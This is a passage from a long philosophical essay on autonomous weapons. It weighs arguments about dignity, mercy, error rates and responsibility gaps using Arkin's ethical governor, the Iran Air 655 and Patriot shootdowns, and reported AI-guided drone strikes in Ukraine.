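Their argument also works only if the weapon has enough agency to take the choice of target away from the officer, but too little to have duties. They grant that an unsophisticated weapon is only a tool. The objection therefore doesn't apply to a crude landmine, but it might apply to one that could tell soldiers from civilians. Purves and co-authors accepted much the same result in 2015, adding that the smarter mine's accuracy could outweigh the objection. The objection would be an awkward basis for a treaty, because it could begin to apply to weapons as they get better at sparing civilians.

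### A death that somebody has considered

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) separates whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from whether it ought to make them at all. He argues from law, where a defendant has the right to have people hear the case and question the rule, because any rule can fit a particular case badly. Asaro thinks that killing without this kind of consideration is arbitrary, even if the target was lawful, so each use of force needs an informed human decision about the lives at stake. If software becomes better than soldiers at recognising civilians, he thinks armies should use it to advise the soldiers.

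In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether using autonomous weapons against anyone, including enemy fighters, might be wrong even if the weapons could obey the law and would save lives on average. If it is, he wrote, no level of performance can justify it. His reason for thinking it wrong was that "machines lack morality and mortality".

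Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, starts from a 1972 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that we must treat people as persons in whatever we intentionally do to them, even in war. On this view, a soldier who checks whether someone is a combatant acknowledges that the person might have a right not to be attacked, but nobody acknowledges this when a machine does the checking.

Sparrow raises a serious objection to his own argument. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows who is there, and a mine kills whoever sets it off. If the people who use these weapons can respect their victims, so can a commander who launches an autonomous weapon. Sparrow notes that the comparison may instead make people more uneasy about missiles and mines, and Heyns counts the lack of a human decision among the reasons for banning landmines. This reply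 is less convincing for artillery, since hardly anyone wants to ban it and a gun crew shelling a map reference considers none of its victims individually. Sharkey (2018), a critic of autonomous weapons, accepts that other weapons also compromise dignity and advises against relying on the dignity argument alone.

Defenders of this view could require only that someone consider each attack, rather than each victim. An artillery commander who decides to shell a particular trench at a particular hour meets that requirement. But autonomous weapons would then differ from artillery only in degree. A drone that may attack only vehicles in one field for the next ten minutes is closer to a shell than to a mine, which may lie in place for years before it explodes.

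Sparrow falls back on the claim that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because people understand it as contempt. He cites a survey showing strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and infers that most people think such killing treats human beings like vermin. He admits that relying on convention makes the case against these weapons "(much) weaker" than critics might like. Conventions also change and vary between countries. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) observes that China's submissions to a UN expert group repeated essentially all of the Red Cross's objections to these weapons except the one about dignity.

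The same article points out that these violations of dignity would often go unnoticed, since people under attack usually can't tell whether a human approved the strike. This makes it doubtful that the objection is about protecting the victims' own feelings. It does not by itself refute the objection, because a person can be wronged without ever finding out.

### What the victims might prefer

People in the town next to the base would probably rather survive than have a human decide on their deaths. C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel, defends autonomous weapons on this basis in The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*. He says the objection to these weapons concerns what people owe each other, whatever the death is like, so it can't be answered by saying that no military tradition gives enemies a right to a dignified death. But he argues that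 reducing people's risk can itself show respect. He relies on the philosopher Arthur Applbaum's principle that someone who follows a policy that sometimes benefits a person and never disadvantages them can be said to act for that person's sake.

The word "never" makes this a demanding test. In 100 attacks, the soldier who errs 20 per cent of the time picks 20 wrong targets and the machine picks 5. If the machine's 5 are all among the soldier's 20, switching to the machine spares 15 people and makes nobody worse off. If its errors fall on different people, the switch spares 20 but kills 5 whom the soldier would have left alone. Everyone might still choose the machine beforehand if the errors were spread evenly, because each person's risk would fall. But if the machine tends to mistake farmers' tools for rifles, the farmers' risk could rise while everyone else's fell, and an army could not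 then justify the switch to the farmers as being for their sake.

Heyns would answer that if the killing is wrong in itself, a lower death toll cannot make it right. This position is consistent, but under it people in the town would have to accept a greater chance of dying for the sake of a principle about how they die. Asaro's proposal to use the better software as an adviser avoids that added risk when a person has time to take the advice, but it may not when the person has only 7 seconds. Asaro leaves room for a treaty to exempt anti-missile defences. Shooting down a missile does not violate anyone's dignity, but shooting down a friendly jet by mistake could violate its crew's.

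### Moral weight and mercy

Heyns also wanted a human being to "internalize" the loss of each life in war. For Skerker and colleagues, this can mean that a soldier who has killed needs a quiet moment afterwards, or feels agent-regret, the regret of someone who has caused harm without being at fault. They acknowledge that experienced soldiers may feel little, and require only that the person be capable of such feelings.

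It is not obvious why anyone's later distress should matter to the dead. Heyns answers partly from history. He writes that after the world wars, people who had personally taken the central military decisions founded the United Nations to prevent another, and he hopes that those who feel the harm war does will be slower to return to it. The evidence is thin, because people also made the decisions in the First World War, and a second followed within a generation. The distress also falls mostly on soldiers, who seldom decide whether to go to war. Purves and co-authors considered whether sparing soldiers this burden counts in favour of machines, and replied that sending sociopaths to fight would also spare them.

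The argument from mercy is more concrete. It holds that an army using autonomous weapons could obey the law perfectly and still kill people whom a human soldier would have let go. Robert Graves was unwilling to shoot the bathing German, although the law allowed it. Heyns warns that weapons built to meet the legal minimum can never do more than the law requires. Pfaff draws a comparison with a judge who, by imagining being in the defendant's place, finds a reason for leniency that nobody had written down.

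But the discretion that let Graves hold back also let his sergeant fire. Discretion allows revenge as well as mercy, and replacing soldiers with machines removes both. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often soldiers spare people they may lawfully kill, compared with how often they kill people unlawfully. The first is especially hard to measure, since few soldiers report the shots they chose not to take.

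Commanders could build restraint into a weapon, such as an instruction to ignore anyone who is unarmed. Defenders of mercy would call this a policy rather than mercy, because nobody has looked at the unarmed person and relented. The person spared might not care about the difference. Soldiers also have to see a person to show him mercy, so the argument is strongest for infantry at close range and weak for artillery crews or an officer watching a radar track.

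### When software supplies the reason

The objection about reasons seems not to apply to a decision aid, because a person still acts. The officer has beliefs and desires, and can fire to protect the people in the barracks. People often act well on reasons they take from others, as when a commander trusts a radar operator who reports a missile.

But the commander can ask the operator why, while the officer may be unable to find out why the software recommended "probable missile, engage". This need not matter much for a factual claim. If the software has been right in thousands of realistic tests, its record is good evidence, as an operator's would be. It matters more when the recommendation contains an evaluation. If the screen also reads "civilian harm acceptable" and the officer fires because of that, the officer has not taken the possible deaths into account in their own reasoning. On this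 one point the officer acts like the sociopath, following the rules but not treating the harm as a reason.

Pfaff thinks that people who act on a decision aid's output still show respect for those affected, even with a machine between them. Asaro is stricter, saying that a poorly trained person who must rapidly approve a stream of targets "may be no better than an automaton", and that designing such a system is itself irresponsible. By that standard, putting the officer in the loop for 7 seconds would not be enough.

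Under Skerker and colleagues' argument, an officer may use a decision aid as long as the officer really chooses the target, because the enemy's permission to attack was given to the officer. The argument is less clear about an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen. That officer may have handed over the decision, just as an accountant who sends a client's papers to another firm and signs whatever comes back has handed over the work.

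## The view that machines may decide because people decide badly under pressure

The officer with 7 seconds to decide may be exhausted, frightened, or angry about friends who died the day before, so some people would rather leave the decision to a machine. They claim that it would kill fewer of the wrong people, and that this matters more than how it reaches its decisions. They can hold this view without believing that the machine has practical wisdom or understands what a death means.

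The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known defender of this view. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he is convinced that machines can eventually behave better than soldiers in war, though he does not expect any machine to behave perfectly. He thinks that behaving better than soldiers is enough to make them worth building.

Arkin's first reason is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether the man in a doorway is holding a rifle or a broom may die by waiting, so soldiers sometimes shoot first. A commander can accept the loss of a robot, so it can hold its fire until the identification is more certain. It also has no fear or anger to distort its decisions. Arkin expects robots to have better sensors than people, including radar that sees through walls, and to combine reports from many sources much faster than people can. People under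 stress tend to ignore or distort information that contradicts what they already believe, which psychologists call "scenario fulfilment", and robots need not share this tendency. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, and its presence might deter some.

The argument about self-protection works best for a ground robot that has nobody behind it to protect. It is weaker at the officer's base because, although the air defence software has no life to lose, the people in the barracks do. Waiting too long to stop a missile gets them killed whether a person or a machine causes the delay.

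### What soldiers reported in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from a survey by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team (2006), which questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines serving in Iraq. The survey was the first in its series to ask about battlefield ethics, according to the US Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*.

About 10 per cent of the soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated noncombatants by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent overall thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that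 they would report a fellow soldier or Marine who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Pressure made mistreatment more likely, as Arkin's argument predicts. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

These are bad results, but most of them concern attitudes. None of the figures Arkin quotes shows how often soldiers shot at the wrong people, which is the error rate an autonomous weapon would have to beat. The mistreatment soldiers admitted to was also mostly the kind that happens when troops search houses and man checkpoints, and a drone can't replace soldiers in a house search.

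Arkin also cites the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall, who claimed that only about 15 per cent of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the chance. Later historians doubted that Marshall ever collected such data. If the figure were right, it would be odd to count it against soldiers on moral grounds. Some of the men who didn't fire may have been sparing people they could lawfully have killed, as Robert Graves did, whereas a weapon that fired whenever its rules required it would not have spared those people.

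Arkin's list of the causes of war crimes includes heavy losses that make troops want revenge, inexperience, unclear orders, and pressure from above for a high body count. A machine would not seek revenge, but unless someone built in a limit, it would carry out an unclear order or a commander's demand for a high body count just as it would any other instruction.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's proposed limit is an "ethical governor", named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running at a safe speed. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out. Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype for a simulated drone. A person must first authorise the use of lethal force and accept responsibility for it. The governor then puts each proposed attack through four checks:

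1. **Identification.** The sensors assign the target to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, with a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold set before the mission, the drone may not attack.
2. **Prohibitions.** The governor turns the sensor data into statements such as "the target is near a hospital" and compares them with a list of forbidden attacks. The list contains the laws of war and any limits specific to the mission. A single match blocks the attack.
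3. **Obligations.** At least one rule of engagement must require the attack. If none does, the drone holds fire, even though nothing forbids it to shoot.
4. **Civilian harm.** The governor takes the most effective weapon on board and searches for the release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings, leaving out any point that breaks a prohibition. It then compares that harm with a limit that depends on the target's importance. If the harm is too great, it tries the next weapon, and if no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

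In short:

attack allowed = certain enough of the target AND no prohibition applies AND at least one rule requires it AND expected harm is within the limit

The design is cautious, since the system holds fire if any check fails. In one simulated test, the governor stopped an attack on enemy fighters at a funeral because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property.

Another test shows how much the governor's decisions depend on what people feed into it. The drone finds a convoy in a zone where it may attack, and the software identifies the convoy as an enemy one with enough confidence to proceed. There is a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies, and one of the mission's rules requires attacks on enemy convoys. The governor starts with a 500-pound bomb, which in the prototype's invented figures has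 a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 20 per cent for a Hellfire missile. It rejects a release point that would damage the hospital, then chooses one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and allows the attack.

The prototype uses a single number, the target's importance on a scale from 1 to 5, to determine whether the people in the taxi may die. A rating of 1 permits no harm to civilians, 2 permits "low" harm, 3 and 4 "medium" harm, and 5 "high" harm. The researchers had rated small groups of enemy vehicles in this area at 2. At 1, the governor would have had to find an attack that left the taxi unharmed or call off the attack. Two conscientious officers could disagree about that rating, or about whether killing a taxi driver and passengers is "low" harm, and sensor data could not settle the disagreement. The governor applies a judgement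 about proportionality that people made beforehand.

Somebody also has to judge in what order the governor should consider weapons. It starts with the most effective weapon and stops once the expected harm is acceptable, so it never checks whether a Hellfire would have spared the taxi. An officer who takes the duty of precaution seriously might want it to consider the smaller weapon first, even at the risk of losing the convoy. Engineers could easily reverse the order.

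All of this also assumes that the first check works. If the sensors classify a bus full of schoolchildren as a troop carrier with high confidence, the system can still approve the attack even if every later check runs perfectly. Arkin lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" still to be solved, and says it is too early to know whether the project will succeed. Identification also failed in two well-documented air defence disasters, one of which Arkin uses as evidence against human judgement.

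### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The ship's computers had recorded the sensor data, so his team could compare it with the crew's memories.

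| Local time | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending identification code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | About 40 miles away, at 4,000 feet | The ship begins radio warnings and gets no answer |
| 10:20 | 34 miles away, at 6,160 feet, still sending only 6760 | The identification supervisor reports a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
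| 10:21 | 29 miles away, at 7,000 feet | The crew reports an F-14 to headquarters. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge this |
| 10:22 | 20 miles away, at about 10,000 feet | The captain had planned to fire at this distance, but waits |
| 10:23 | 16 miles away, at 11,230 feet | A petty officer starts reporting that the aircraft is descending. The captain decides to fire |
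| 10:24 | 10 miles away, at 12,950 feet and still climbing | The ship launches two missiles |

The false military code probably came from a different aircraft. The identification supervisor was checking the airliner's transponder with a separate device that did not automatically follow the aircraft on his screen. For almost 90 seconds, the device stayed set to an area near the airport. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals a long way that morning, and Fogarty concluded that the device could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

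Once the crew believed they were facing an F-14, they fitted later evidence to that belief. The petty officer's console showed the aircraft climbing throughout, but he reported that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. Navy medical experts suggested scenario fulfilment as the cause. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might simply have confused altitude with range, which was decreasing. The captain's air warfare adviser passed the reports on without looking at his own console. The captain was occupied with the gunboats, and the large screen he was watching could not show altitude.

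Later accounts sometimes give the machine too much credit. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. The inquiry does not support that. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". It correctly displayed a steady climb and a code of the kind airliners send, though military aircraft can send such codes too. The crew misread or ignored good data, but Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner.

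Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system. This matters for Arkin's argument because it is good evidence that frightened people had made the information worse. It is much less clear that software would have held fire if it had been making the decision. Crowe believed that, without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". It had left a military airfield, was flying straight towards the ship and was not answering warnings. Software working under the same rules would have had those facts too.

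A system that learned from experience might have done no better. In the month before the disaster, American ships in the region issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to commercial ones. A network trained on those cases would have learned that challenged aircraft are almost never airliners. But over 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area each week, and crews did not challenge most of the airliners they saw. A network trained on all that traffic would have given airliners a much higher probability. Someone would have had to choose between the two sets of data, probably without knowing how much the choice mattered.

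People on another ship also did better with much the same information. The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and was not in a gunfight. Two of its crew read the aircraft's code and altitude and took it for a flight carrying pilgrims. Their captain judged that it was no threat to his own ship, partly because it was sending no fighter radar signals. The contrast supports Arkin's claim that pressure damages judgement, but it also suggests that calmer people elsewhere could check the decision, a remedy he does not consider. Their doubts would have to reach the ship in time, and the officer in charge of tactics on the Sides did not remember hearing his own crew's assessment.

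Fogarty and Crowe recommended showing altitude on the large screen, indicating whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and looking for a way to make the identification device follow the selected aircraft. These changes would have given the captain better information and left the decision with him. The disaster is therefore a stronger argument for better decision aids than for autonomous weapons.

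### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, computers in the American Patriot air defence system misidentified two allied aircraft, and Patriots shot them down, killing three people. The computers classify what the radar detects and, as MIT Technology Review explains, show the results to the crew as icons on a screen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 in the morning on 23 March. The official British accident summary describes a case very close to that of the officer at the base. The jet's identification system was not working properly, and the battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably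 have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

The Register (2004) quotes the British defence minister Ivor Caplin, who attributed the accident partly to inexperienced American troops who were "heavily reliant on technology" and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the jet. Training had made this worse. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a US Army briefing that said Patriot officers had spent 12 years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles and lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the sky.

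A day or two later, another Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot attacked the radar. Then on 2 April Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was on his way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, writes that the system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The launchers were on standby, but the crew had left the system in automatic mode. When an officer ordered the launchers made ready, the system fired automatically, and its missiles hit the jet. By Scharre's account, the crew believed the ballistic missile was real, but nobody decided to fire.

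SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), later found that Patriot had been given too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The panel also blamed poor identification systems and the difficulty of combining Patriot's data with that of other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as saying that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that the panel was puzzled why nobody had properly fixed it.

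The crew in 1988 would have done better to trust their consoles, and the crew in 2003 to doubt theirs. Neither "trust the machine" nor "trust your training" would have worked in both cases, because the error began with people in 1988 and with software in 2003. Two accidents are too few to establish how readily operators accept a machine's mistakes, but experiments on automation bias can test this.

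The Tornado case does give Arkin some support, though. The crew were beside their radar and thought a missile was heading for it. If the battery had been unmanned, its commander could have set it to wait for better evidence and accepted the risk of losing some expensive equipment. But this works only if the commander chooses that setting, and an army short of radars may well set the machine to protect itself.

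### How many mistakes are acceptable

Even a very good air defence system will eventually shoot down the wrong aircraft. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), argue that such errors do not by themselves make autonomous weapons impermissible. Everything engineers build can fail, so they work to a tolerance, a failure rate that society has decided to accept, and a public authority checks that they meet it. Simpson and Müller want governments to regulate autonomous weapons similarly.

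They ask whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, rather than simply adding up lives saved and lost. Sending a machine instead of a soldier protects the soldier, but it would be unfair if it moved the danger to civilians. On their account, an army may use the weapon if civilians face no more risk from it than from human troops. A weapon could therefore save many soldiers' lives and still fail this test because it killed a few more civilians.

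MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, reaches a similar conclusion by analogy with human institutions. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, but nobody closes the courts or sacks every judge who makes a mistake. He argues that if people accept fallible humans in these roles, they should accept machines that perform as well or better. He also thinks programmers have an advantage over soldiers because they can work without the pressure of battle, consult others and have colleagues check for bias.

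That advantage is real for decisions people can foresee, such as how much risk to a town justifies intercepting a missile. Deciding this in an office is probably better than leaving it to someone with 7 seconds to act. The advantage is smaller when the task is to recognise what is in the sky at the time. MacIntosh himself says perception is harder to automate than applying rules, and perception failed in the Patriot cases. Programmers had plenty of time to write Patriot's criteria for recognising a missile, but a Tornado jet still met them.

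*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* objects that the claim of moral superiority confuses consistency with morality. A system can follow its rules every time and still do something indefensible when conditions differ from those its designers expected. Someone who defends only the tolerable-error argument can accept this, since that argument already counts such cases as errors. The chapter also concedes that a commander who refuses a more accurate system because an older method feels morally safer has accepted avoidable deaths, and is not innocent just because a person made each decision.

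### What the comparison would take

To apply either argument, an army needs to know how often people and machines make mistakes in the same conditions, and it hardly ever does. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put Patriot's rate of attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 at 18 per cent of engagements and called it unacceptable. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Adding the two allied jets makes eleven engagements, and two of eleven is 18 per cent. If those eleven were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent.

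The rate also depends on the denominator. The Defense Science Board pointed out that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the war, with up to 60 Patriot units deployed, so there were millions of occasions on which a unit might have mistaken a friend for a missile. Two shootdowns among millions of occasions look like a tiny failure rate. A pilot would want to know the risk per flight, but an officer looking at a symbol that means "missile" would want to know how often that symbol is wrong. In 2003, it was wrong for about one in five of the targets Patriot fired at.

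Tests can supply more cases than wars do, but testers would have to run about 3,000 independent trials without a fatal mistake to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon makes fewer than one such mistake in 1,000 engagements. They could run the trials in simulation, but only for situations they thought to simulate, and an enemy will look for the ones they missed. If 100 batteries run the same software, an untested situation can cause the same mistake in all of them at once, whereas 100 tired officers will tend to make different mistakes.

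The figures for people are no better, because after most strikes nobody reliably establishes who was killed. Armies therefore don't know how often their soldiers are wrong, and this problem remains in recent wars in which software helped to choose targets. If an army could give a soldier the same software as an aid, the autonomous weapon has to do better than a person helped by the best available machine, not just better than a soldier working alone. It might still do so when there are only 7 seconds to decide, because the person may use them up just reading the screen.

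A machine with a lower error rate can still cause more deaths if it leads an army to attack more often. In the earlier example, the soldier picks 20 wrong targets in 100 attacks and the machine picks 5. If the machine makes attacks so cheap and safe that the army carries out 400 instead of 100, it also picks 20 wrong targets, and beyond 400 it picks more than the soldier did. Arkin's argument concerns how well each attack is carried out, but people who live near the targets also have reason to care how many attacks there are.

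### Who answers for the remaining deaths

Even if complete data showed that machines clearly made better decisions than people under pressure, someone would still die by mistake, and the family could ask who was to blame. Telling them that more people would have died if humans had made the decisions would not answer that question.

Human decisions do not guarantee accountability either. Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the US Navy over Iran Air 655 and recommended no disciplinary action. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, sent the air warfare adviser a letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain against a screen. Crowe advised withdrawing the letter, and the defence secretary agreed. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the fight with the gunboats and letting an airliner fly into it. Still,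 investigators could question the captain and his crew about what they had believed and why, and Crist could identify an individual who had failed to do his job.

Simpson and Müller would say that blame depends on whether the weapon met its tolerance. If it did not, the blame may lie with the manufacturer who built it badly, the regulator who passed it or the commander who used it anyway. If it did, the death may be nobody's fault, as when a sound bridge collapses in a storm far worse than its builders could reasonably have planned for. By that standard, someone seems to be to blame for the Patriot deaths, because the panel found that people had known about the identification problem and had not fixed it.

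The comparison with a bridge fits less well for the people in the town beside the officer's base. People who use a bridge benefit from it and, in a democracy, have some say over how safe it must be. The townspeople may be citizens of the country the army is fighting, and nobody will have asked them how many mistakes they would tolerate.

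## The view that delegating the decision leaves nobody responsible

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for a problem with machines that learn. When an ordinary machine causes harm, people can usually blame the manufacturer who designed its behaviour or the user who controlled it. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither of them intended or could have predicted. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves a passenger stranded. He thought it would be unfair to blame anyone for that, so society would have to either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

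Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. Put together, the two arguments run as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone or something can fairly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. A person is responsible for an autonomous weapon's choice of target only if that person controlled the choice or could have foreseen it.
3. For some of the weapon's choices, neither the programmers nor the commander meets this condition.
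4. The weapon cannot be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the deaths, and an army may not use the weapon.

The second and third premises come mostly from Matthias, and Sparrow added the rest. Sparrow thinks soldiers owe it even to the enemies they kill that someone answers for the deaths, because otherwise the killing treats those lives as worth nothing.

As it stands, the first premise seems to rule out too much. A gust of wind can carry a shell onto a farmhouse through nobody's fault, and few people conclude that artillery is wrong. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who rejects the argument, states more exactly how an autonomous weapon would differ. A gap exists when nobody is responsible for what a machine did, although a person who had done the same thing would have been. The wind creates no such gap because it does not choose what the shell hits. A gunner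 who chose to fire on an ambulance would be to blame, and an autonomous weapon could make the same choice with no gunner to blame.

### The programmer and the commander

Sparrow compares blaming the programmers with blaming parents for what their adult children do. If the programmers warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army took that risk knowingly. Programmers who left the weapon free to choose also did not pick the target themselves. Those who hid a known fault would still be responsible, as in any ordinary case of negligence.

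The commander seems a better candidate for responsibility. An artillery officer who orders fire accepts the known risk that some shells will land off target. Sparrow considers holding the commander of an autonomous weapon responsible in the same way, but thinks this becomes less fair the more autonomous the weapon is, because the commander's order no longer determines whom it attacks.

Both points depend on the weapon being unpredictable, and a weapon can be unpredictable in one engagement but quite predictable over many. Suppose tests show that it attacks a wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, and that the errors are independent. Then:

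chance of at least one wrong attack = 1 − 0.999ⁿ, where *n* is the number of engagements

An officer who launches the weapon once runs a 0.1 per cent risk that the engagement will go wrong. The chance of at least one such failure is 39 per cent for a brigade that uses it 500 times, and 86 per cent for a ministry that buys it for 2,000 engagements. Officials at the ministry could expect an engagement to go wrong, even if they couldn't say which. The third premise is therefore much weaker for the officials who approve a weapon than for the officer who launches it. The officials can fairly be asked why they accepted the risk, though they may not be to blame, since soldiers might have made more mistakes. The calculation leaves out any situation that nobody thought to test.

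### Whether the machine could take the blame

To be responsible, a machine would have to understand blame, which means grasping that it had done wrong and treating that as a reason to act differently. Having its settings change after an error is not enough. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) thinks robots cannot understand blame, because they care about nothing and cannot respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. He also denies that they can have the intentions criminal law requires. In his view, intentions are bound up with beliefs, desires and emotions that their owner can become conscious of, whereas a robot has only functional states, comparable to those of an immune system. He rejects the comparison with companies, which courts can hold liable, because a company acts through the people who make it up and a robot has no such members.

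Sparrow adds that a responsible agent must be open to punishment, and that punishment must make the wrongdoer worse off. An army could delete or retrain the software, but if the machine cannot suffer, this is closer to repairing a car's brakes than to punishing anyone. People blame the dead even though they can no longer punish them, so being unable to punish a machine may matter less than its lack of understanding.

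A minority of philosophers think that a machine could be to blame. Daniel Dennett argued in 1997 that HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, could properly be blamed because it had beliefs and desires about its own and other people's beliefs and desires. In *A Moral Bind?* (2023), Chomanski mentions his earlier attempt to make sense of holding machines legally responsible, which does not require them to be moral agents.

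Ordinary people are also more willing to blame robots than most philosophers are. In 2012 the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 students play a game in which a humanoid robot, secretly controlled by a person, wrongly told them they had not won 20 dollars. About two-thirds thought the robot was at least partly accountable. They blamed it less than they would have blamed a person, but more than a vending machine. The result is evidence of how people react to a talking robot and gives no reason to think they were right, but it suggests that an army could persuade some of the public to blame the weapon.

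Under Dennett's condition, a drone that recognises trucks in a camera image cannot be morally responsible. If engineers ever built a weapon that understood blame and could suffer, it would probably have a claim not to be sent to its destruction. One of the main reasons for building autonomous weapons is to avoid sending soldiers to their deaths, so sending such a weapon in their place would probably raise a similar objection.

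### The drones near Chasiv Yar

The argument can apply to the Ukrainian drone swarm said to have killed soldiers in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) recounts what the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist. The drones flew without a video or control link, in a mode that made them search for targets and attack whatever they found. People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the swarm had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

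The evidence is weak. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Ukraine officially prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. The German broadcaster ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presented the story as a weapons manufacturer's claim. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in making drones sound effective. Several outlets carried the account, but they relied on him, so their agreement adds little support.

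If the account is true, it is a poor example of a responsibility gap, because an instruction to kill everyone in a field leaves the machine little to decide. Kokhanovskyy said of the swarm, "we know everything will be dead". Whoever ordered the launch decided whether, when and where to send the drones, and expected anyone there to die. They did not know who the victims would be, but neither does an officer who shells a trench. If a medic or a surrendering soldier had been in the area, the people who launched the swarm would have been to blame for that death too, because they had set the drones to attack everything. The programmers who built such a mode would share the blame.

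The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia is better documented. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that investigators found cameras and small computers but no antennas in drones of this type, and that none of the about six drones in the group was transmitting. The New York Times photographed the computers in two other drones, but not the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that local air defence officials say Russia had been aiming such drones at civilian objects, including petrol pumps and propane tanks. Nobody chose the wall that the drone crashed into short of the petrol station, or the people near it, but anyone who sends explosives to a petrol station in a city can foresee that customers may die, whatever the software does in the last few seconds.

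A real responsibility gap would require a more careful commander. Suppose an officer sends a swarm over trenches that civilians left long ago. The drones have passed thorough tests and attack only armed soldiers and military trucks. One of them kills two medics carrying a stretcher, because from above the poles look like a rocket launcher. Even this may not be a gap, because a soldier who made the same mistake at dusk might have an excuse, and then the deaths are an accident by Himmelreich's definition. But if the medics were in plain view with red crosses on their backs, any competent soldier would have held fire, and a soldier who shot them would be to blame. The drone is not to blame, and the officer had no warning. Such cases are possible, but they are a small part of what an autonomous weapon might do wrong.

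### Replies from the chain of command

Himmelreich himself replied in 2019 that the officer did control whether the medics died. On his account, a commander controls an outcome if, across a range of circumstances, one available order would lead to it and another would not. The officer could have left the drones in their boxes. Commanders control what their troops do in the same way, since they do not pull the triggers themselves. The reply answers the claim that a machine's choice always breaks the commander's control. It leaves open whether the officer knew enough to be responsible, because someone who lends a car to a careful friend also controls, in this sense, whether the friend crashes.

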